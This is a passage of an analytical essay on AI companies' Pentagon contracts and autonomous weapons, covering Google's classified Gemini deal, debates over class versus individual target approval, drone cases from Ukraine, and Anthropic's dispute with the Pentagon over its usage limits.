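Five months after the revision, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," with uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. An amended OpenAI contract has a section on "System Oversight," which the government blacked out entirely. The Google documents released so far contain no such section, but many of the documents are heavily redacted, and the government had not yet handed over Google's papers on classified networks.

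In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gave its staff access to Gemini for unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Google lost its early lead there when ChatGPT and Grok joined in August 2026.

The more important agreement came in April 2026, when Google allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* notes that such networks handle mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "(including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control."

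The words "including target selection" come closer to addressing who approves targets than anything in Google's 2018 or 2025 principles. But the clause allows autonomous weapons if the oversight is appropriate, and it does not define "appropriate," which is just as flexible in Directive 3000.09. Approval of a class of targets, with an officer watching and able to call off the attack, could plausibly satisfy the clause.

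The clause is also a weak restriction. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own. And Google cannot see what users do with Gemini on networks cut off from the internet. These terms come largely from The Information, which relied on an anonymous source, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. A source confirmed the "all lawful use" terms to Axios, and a Google spokesperson repeated the substance of the weapons clause, but the contract is classified.

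Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, even though it had advanced in the contest. Google cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg reviewed records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The 2025 revision may explain the withdrawal, because Manyika and Hassabis wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed custom development or used widely available technology. The Pentagon may therefore be able to use Gemini in a weapon that Google would decline to help build.

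The day before the April deal became public, more than 580 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, which Hassabis passed to policy staff. Turner resigned in June after Google signed the deal without his proposals. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that two more researchers left in October. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and policies.

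Turner argues that the deal appears to violate DeepMind's 2018 pledge. In his longer account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he considers the defense that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons is different from supporting them. He answers that a company that gives up its power to restrict uses cannot use its ignorance of them as an excuse. His argument is strong on the pledge's wording, which covers support as well as manufacture. It is harder to tell whether Google has already broken the pledge, since that depends partly on what the Pentagon does with Gemini in secret.

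### What made the limits last or fail

Clearpath's 2014 promise was easier to keep than Google's because it covered much less. Clearpath gave up one kind of weapon, which it did not make, and could still sell vehicles to armies. Google gave up all weapons while developing a technology with uses in almost every part of the military. As Google's models became more general, whether one counted as a permitted military tool or a forbidden weapon depended more on how the customer used it than on how Google designed it.

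The limits also affected the two businesses differently. Gariepy expected to lose some military contracts, but he found that the letter helped him recruit engineers, and a factory automation company now owns Clearpath. Google gave up only a few million dollars with Maven, but its losses grew. Later in 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Turner attributes this to the principles, although Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the required certifications. In March 2026, the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. Refusal had also become riskier by then, since the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused similar terms.

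At both companies, a few people could change the policy without anyone else's consent. Clearpath's founders adopted theirs after a staff debate and an internal poll, but staff could not veto later changes, and control has since passed to Rockwell. Google's executives removed theirs with a blog post. No signatory can rewrite the 2018 pledge, but signatories can ignore it because it provides for no inspections or penalties. At Google, enforcement came mainly from employees, who ended Google's work on Maven in 2018, when the contract was small, but failed to stop the classified deal in 2026.

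## Where the positions part, and what the evidence shows

All four companies have said that people should keep some control over lethal weapons, but most of the wording they use could describe several different rules. Those rules are easier to tell apart when applied to a single attack.

### Does class approval count as a decision to kill?

Suppose again that a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The drones must look for tanks one at a time, and a tank they find behind a barn may belong to another unit. According to Just Security, attacking that tank would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even inside the original search area. If the swarm then violated the law of war, it is unclear whether anyone could hold the commander responsible.

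The best reason to call this a human decision is that armies already accept something similar with artillery. Nobody doubts that a gunner who shells a wood full of hidden tanks decided to kill, even though the gunner sees none of them. But a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed, so the gunner's judgment about that place, including whether civilians are there, still applies on impact. The drones may strike somewhere the commander never considered. If the tanks drive from an open field into a village, the commander has accepted only the risk to civilians in the field.

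Approving a class of targets is a decision to kill in the sense that a person intended the deaths and can answer for them. Whether it is also a judgment about the particular attack depends on how much of what the commander knew at launch is still true when the drone dives.

Anduril's stated position would let the drones keep hunting, because a commander launched them and will answer for the result. Its president, Christian Brose, would be warier if civilians had had no warning to leave the area. Shield AI's position depends on what Brandon Tseng means by the "human decision" he insists on. The drones may continue if he means the order to destroy the formation, but they must get new approval or break off if he means the decision to strike a particular tank.

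The most natural reading of Clearpath's 2014 promise rules out this swarm, because no human makes the final decision about the tank behind the barn. The promise would not rule out drones that send back a picture and wait for a human to decide. Google's 2018 principles excluded the swarm no matter who approved the targets. Its 2026 Pentagon contract would allow Gemini to be used in one under "appropriate" oversight.

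Asking again often takes less time than the debate implies. At ten seconds per target, a reviewer needs two minutes for a scattered formation of twelve tanks, so the obstacle there is the radio link rather than the workload. A thousand targets would take just under three hours, and a million would take one person about 116 days without a break. That rules out individual approval if a single person commands a million drones, as Brandon Tseng imagines, but a large force could still manage it, because 1,000 reviewers could get through the same million targets in under three hours.

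Real workloads are nearer the low end for now. The US Army used AI to identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment and thinks better tools could raise that to 5,000, according to a government watchdog report relayed in Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. At ten seconds each, reviewing 5,000 targets would take about 14 hours, which two people could cover in shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 100 people a full working day. The number of people needed to approve targets individually therefore depends mostly on how carefully they review each one.

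A reported Ukrainian test shows how little approving a class of targets can specify. Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 with a "Terminator mode" switched on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist. The crew decided to kill, but the class they approved was apparently whatever the drones could find. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed.

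No experiment can settle this disagreement because it is partly about what "decision" means. A rule could settle it in practice by specifying when a selection expires, such as after a fixed number of minutes or once the group disperses or leaves the area. The Pentagon could include such a rule in its pending revision of Directive 3000.09, and a company could add one to its own policy.

### Does autonomy make attacks more accurate?

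In an interview at an arms fair near Paris in June 2026, Shield AI co-founder Ryan Tseng said that munitions using the company's Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts, including Ukraine (Trimble, 2026, *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). He said the rate for GPS-guided munitions had fallen below 5% under jamming.

The figures come from the company, and Trimble's article doesn't give the number of launches or the kinds of target. Ryan Tseng's direct quote is also narrower than the summary. He said that "the best" autonomous weapons exceed 75%, so the average may be lower. Still, a large improvement is plausible, because a munition that navigates by camera can stay on course when an enemy jams the satellite signal that other munitions rely on.

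This comparison does not test human approval. A person usually chooses a GPS-guided munition's coordinates beforehand, and a person may also choose the targets for many Hivemind munitions. The gain could come entirely from better navigation and steering.

A hit rate also does not measure whether the weapon chose the right target. Suppose an area holds 20 tanks and 200 tractors, and the software recognizes 95% of the tanks but mistakes 5% of the tractors for tanks. The drones will then attack 19 tanks and 10 tractors, so about a third of the attacks are on tractors. If three quarters of the attacks on each hit the vehicle they were aimed at, the hit rate is 75% for both. These numbers are invented, but where civilian objects far outnumber military ones, even a small error rate produces many wrong attacks.

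Better steering can still protect civilians, even if a weapon's software is no better at telling a tank from a tractor. When 95 of 100 munitions miss, those 95 explode away from their targets. A weapon that reliably reaches its target needs fewer launches and causes fewer stray explosions.

Two cases from the war in Ukraine show the difference between steering a drone and selecting its target. In one, Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 with small drones launched from trucks. It launched 117 drones and struck more than 40 aircraft, according to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Vasyl Maliuk, who ran the operation as head of Ukraine's security service, said each operator had a specific aircraft as a target, UNN reported. Some drones lost their signal on the way and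 switched to AI to follow a planned route, according to a statement from the service quoted by Janes.

People had therefore chosen the targets, and the drones could finish the attack without a link. This weakens Palmer Luckey's argument that an enemy can make the whole system fail by breaking the remote link. But these targets were unusually easy to select, because they were large bombers parked at known bases and planners could study them for months. The same method would not find a column of vehicles that moved an hour ago.

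Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence," according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, because captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. It adds that Russia has kept using the drone despite civilian casualties.

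This is good evidence that the V2U flies without an operator, but weaker evidence about how it chooses targets. Much of it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and it includes no count of correct and mistaken attacks. In an earlier case, according to Just Security, some analysts concluded that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked convoys in Libya autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

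The best-documented civilian deaths involve a different Russian drone, the Molniya. On July 6, 2026, one exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, its operators had sent it to the station and left it to pick the exact target, most likely a propane tank. The drone hit a wall before it reached the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that investigators found code on the drone's computer listing the kinds of objects it had been trained to attack.

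In this strike, humans chose a civilian site, and the drone failed to fly around a building. Critics of autonomous weapons can cite the strike, but not as a case of mistaken identity. A person approving the final target would presumably have approved the tank, and might or might not have steered the drone past the wall.

The strike also shows why the definition of an error matters. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 defined an unintended engagement as force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 version covers only force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch warned that this seems to exclude unintended harm from an attack on the intended target, although a Pentagon official said the change was intended to broaden the definition. On the narrower reading, an American drone that crashed the same way might not count as an unintended engagement.

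### Is individual approval a real check?

Individual approval improves accuracy only if the reviewer catches mistakes rather than approving every target. In the tractor example, a reviewer who spots nine of the ten prevents most of the harm.

Witnesses raised this problem on September 16, 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes one of them, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She told lawmakers that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

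Her testimony was largely about software that recommends targets to people, not weapons that select their own. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, draws the same line in Task & Purpose between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A human still approves each target the software recommends, at least formally, while nobody approves the individual targets of a weapon under class approval. Evidence that people approve bad recommendations with little scrutiny shows that individual approval can be a formality, but not that a weapon would choose better alone.

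The clearest account of hurried review also concerns recommendation software. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists a 2024 +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man, though they knew the software was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examine each target independently.

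If the officers' account is right, a 20-second review, twice as long as the one in the calculation above, was almost worthless because it did not check what was most likely to be wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, who leads AI research at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts more generally that human reviewers can catch every AI mistake. A human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation," she says in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. She is talking about language models that sift through thousands of documents, which are much harder to check than a picture of a vehicle.

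Defenders of class approval can point out that a commander who sets the area and the kind of target before launch may have hours to find out whether civilians are there, while a reviewer during the attack has seconds. But the commander cannot catch a mistake the weapon makes after launch, such as identifying a tractor as a target. The two checks catch different errors, so a force with a working communications link to the weapon has good reason to use both.

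Interviews and testimony can show that review sometimes fails, but not how often. A trial could measure this by showing reviewers the weapon's own images, with known mistakes mixed in, under different time limits. Testers would count the mistakes the reviewers caught and the valid targets they wrongly rejected. Running the same software on the same images without a reviewer would then show what the human adds, which Shield AI's hit rates do not measure.

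### Who should set the limit?

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep a limit the Pentagon had rejected. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion on the blog Bot Mutiny. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

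On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. This label is usually applied to firms from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was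 part of that risk, the firm reports.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California decision (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, so the September ruling stood.

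Luckey thinks Anthropic was wrong to set such a limit at all. In an interview quoted in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he said decisions about how the government uses AI should stay "in the hands of the people." He thinks a defense company that goes beyond what legislators and elected leaders decide is helping to replace democracy with a "corporatocracy." Voters cannot remove Anthropic's board the way they can remove a government. If one company's product became essential, its terms of use could give that company an effective veto over how the country fights.

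Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. His main argument for the weapons limit was that today's models are not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, and he did not rule out such weapons forever. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly warns that nobody can reliably predict how AI systems will behave in conditions unlike their training, though it concedes that there is a serious case for military autonomy.

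A supplier is well placed to make that judgment about its own product, and declining a sale is different from dictating policy. The Pentagon quickly reached agreements with OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the government from doing anything. Even Brose, who opposes company vetoes, says a company should decline government work if it cannot accept how its product will be used. Anthropic, however, wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon while keeping its limits, which is the arrangement Brose objects to.

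Anthropic's limit may also matter less for weapons than the dispute suggests. The drone in Zaporizhzhia ran on a computer module that costs a few hundred dollars, and such drones do not need a large language model to recognize a propane tank. The limit does not clearly require a human to approve each target, either. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic draws its red line at weapons that select and engage targets "with no human involvement." A supervisor who watches a swarm and can stop it is involved, even without approving individual targets.

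Luckey's principle is to leave the decision to the law, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control. Directive 3000.09 leaves the level of human judgment open and, as Human Rights Watch noted in 2023, does not make clear who decides it. A company that promises to follow the law therefore commits to very little about who approves targets.

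Elected officials have not made most of these choices either. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, that no weapon had yet been required to go through its senior review. Companies also help shape the rules they say they will follow. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, industry leaders are taking a larger role in policy on the testing and oversight of technologies they have a financial stake in. It names Anduril as one of the two companies leading the growth in Pentagon AI contracts.

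The full appeals court could decide how far the Pentagon may go in punishing a supplier that refuses its terms. Congress, but not the court, could decide what a human must approve before a weapon attacks. The title of the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, suggests such a rule.
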